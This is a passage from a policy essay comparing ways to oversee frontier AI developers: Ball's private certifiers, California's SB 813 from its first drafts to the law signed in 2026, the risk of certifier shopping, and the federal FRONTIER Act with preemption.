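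Ball replies that companies join voluntarily. That choice would be less free if courts or legislators made developers fully liable for misuse, because few could then afford to refuse the protection. Victims would have no choice. Someone injured by a criminal who used a certified model could recover damages from its developer only by proving recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

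### SB 813 from proposal to law

California has enacted part of this idea. Its SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' records, which legislators replaced with an AI proposal in 2025. The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball held a fellowship when he wrote his framework. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how far the bill moved from his plan:

| Version | Who approves certifiers | What a certified developer gains |
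|---|---|---|
| **First AI text, 2025** | Attorney general | A defence against injury claims |
| **Amended text, 2025** | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which victims can rebut |
| **January 2026** | A new commission under the Government Operations Agency | No protection from lawsuits |
| **June 2026** | A new seven-member commission under the Business and Consumer Services Agency | No protection from lawsuits |
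| **Law signed September 9, 2026** | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit |

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists opponents of the bill's January version on both sides, with the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet on one and trial lawyers and a children's advocacy group on the other. TechNet complained that the bill no longer offered companies a clear incentive to take part.

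The proposed commission revived the arguments of 2024. The June text let the governor choose five of the seven members. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the youth-led group Encode objected that one branch of government would have too much influence, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which the bill did not specify. By the end of August, legislators had dropped the commission and given its work to the Government Operations Agency, as they had done with the Division two years earlier.

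The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An auditing firm then applies by submitting its qualifications and planned tests. If the agency approves the firm, developers can hire it at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency will also set procedures for suspending a firm that has conflicts of interest, misrepresents its work or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

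No developer has to hire one of these firms. The firms must report their methods, funding and conflicts of interest to the agency and the legislature each year, but they don't have to report what they found inside any company. The law creates a supply of approved auditors without much demand for them. That supply could still be useful, because industry groups had opposed earlier audit requirements partly on the grounds that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". If California has approved auditors by 2028, that objection will be harder to make, and developers could hire the same firms for the audits that Illinois will require from that year.

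### Shopping for the easiest certifier

A developer that can choose its certifier may choose the most lenient, and certifiers may relax their standards to win customers. Credit rating agencies face a similar incentive, because companies that sell bonds pay them for the ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two established agencies issued higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Ball expects competition among certifiers to improve oversight, but it apparently made credit ratings worse.

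Under his remedy, if the commission revokes a negligent certifier's licence, all of the certifier's clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency.

The threat is less credible when a certifier has many clients. If six of eight developers used the same one, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate. The US government faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. In 2005, prosecutors chose not to try KPMG, one of those four, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared destroying it too. The commission would need smaller penalties that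 it could realistically use, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

Changing who selects and pays the inspector may work better. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013). Under the normal system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

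Neither Ball's plan nor SB 813 includes random assignment. SB 813 bans fees tied to results, but that stops only the crudest form of bribery. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that governments could fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, so evaluators would not depend on any one developer's money. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI than for smoke, because experts still disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model.

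### A federal agency

A federal regulator could apply one set of rules across the country and draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The Department of Commerce already has a small office that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it relies on companies' cooperation. A more powerful agency could work alongside state laws or preempt (replace) them.

#### Where federal policy stands

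The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws while avoiding a strong federal regulator. Its December 2025 order against those laws also threatened to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The White House later argued in a policy framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported. An order on June 2, 2026 invited companies to give the government early access to certain frontier models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that the order set the access period at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

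Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on June 4. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would make the Commerce Department's AI office permanent (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

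In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working that month on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

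Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The coalition in the headline is Chamber of Progress, which two years earlier had dismissed the dangers described in SB 1047 as "speculative fiction".

#### How the FRONTIER Act would work

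The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with much more power than California's Division or New York's DIGIT. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says this official would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The official could also raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so this is the same one-way power Anthropic had suggested for California.

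The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed verifier permanently. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give a private firm hired by the developer a value judgment about how much danger the public should accept. Developers could shop for a lenient verifier here too, although the bill would require Congress's auditors to report annually on the verifiers' independence.

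A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day.

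#### With or without preemption

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts applied the ban to New York's existing law, DIGIT would lose nearly all its work. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law. The June draft had the same feature. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which explains that draft, argues that several enforcers would prevent the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

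That protects against a federal prosecutor who refuses to act, but less against weak rules, because a state could enforce only what the Under Secretary had written. An administration that disliked the law could issue undemanding requirements, and states could not add stricter ones. Federal policy can change quickly. President Trump removed Biden's reporting requirements on his first day in office, although he could not repeal a statute alone.

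Without preemption, companies would face several sets of rules. The duplication might be modest for incident reports, because both California and New York can accept a federal report in place of a state one. Conflicting rules about what a model must do would be a more serious burden. The June draft's three-year limit on preemption is a sensible compromise, because states would recover their powers unless Congress voted to renew it.

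The order in which legislators act also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that the company had specified preemption in far more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress adopted such a plan, state protections could disappear years before a working federal system replaced them.

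#### Whether a federal agency escapes the objections

Like the head of DIGIT, the Under Secretary would be unelected. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president could dismiss, would make the appointment. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not give the Under Secretary the independence that a state could give its own regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing this powerful post in a single line of its definitions, though New York's legislators were almost as brief about DIGIT.

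In August 2026 David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans regard as slow and bureaucratic, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The power to suspend a model would also be far more valuable to a rival, or to a threatened profession, than anything the Division could have done.

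A national agency can be captured too. The FAA, which Amodei offers as a model, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight. The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap in oversight because it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out.

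A federal agency would have more expertise than a state one and be less open to the complaint that one state should not make rules for the whole country. Even Anthropic accepted in its August 2024 letter that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks.

### The alternatives compared

| | Who writes the standards | Who pays | Who can remove the decision-makers | What limits capture |
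|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability after harm** | Companies first, then judges and juries | Companies, and victims when a company cannot pay | California voters can remove judges; jurors serve for one case | Random selection of jurors |
| **Published plans and an elected attorney general (SB 53)** | Each company, for itself | Taxpayers | Voters | Elections and court review, though donors can influence candidates |
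| **Ball's private certifiers** | Competing private bodies | Presumably the developers that join | The commission can revoke a certifier's licence; politicians choose some of the commissioners | A negligent certifier's clients all lose legal protection |
| **SB 813's private certifiers** | Certifiers propose their tests; the Government Operations Agency sets criteria for approving certifiers | Developers that choose to hire one; taxpayers for the agency's work | The agency can end a certifier's approval; the governor can dismiss the agency's head | No fees tied to results; yearly disclosure of funding |
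| **Federal agency (FRONTIER Act)** | Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements; companies write their own plans | Developers pay verifiers; taxpayers presumably pay for the office | Secretary of Commerce and the president | Public comment on rules, court review and yearly reports on verifiers' independence |
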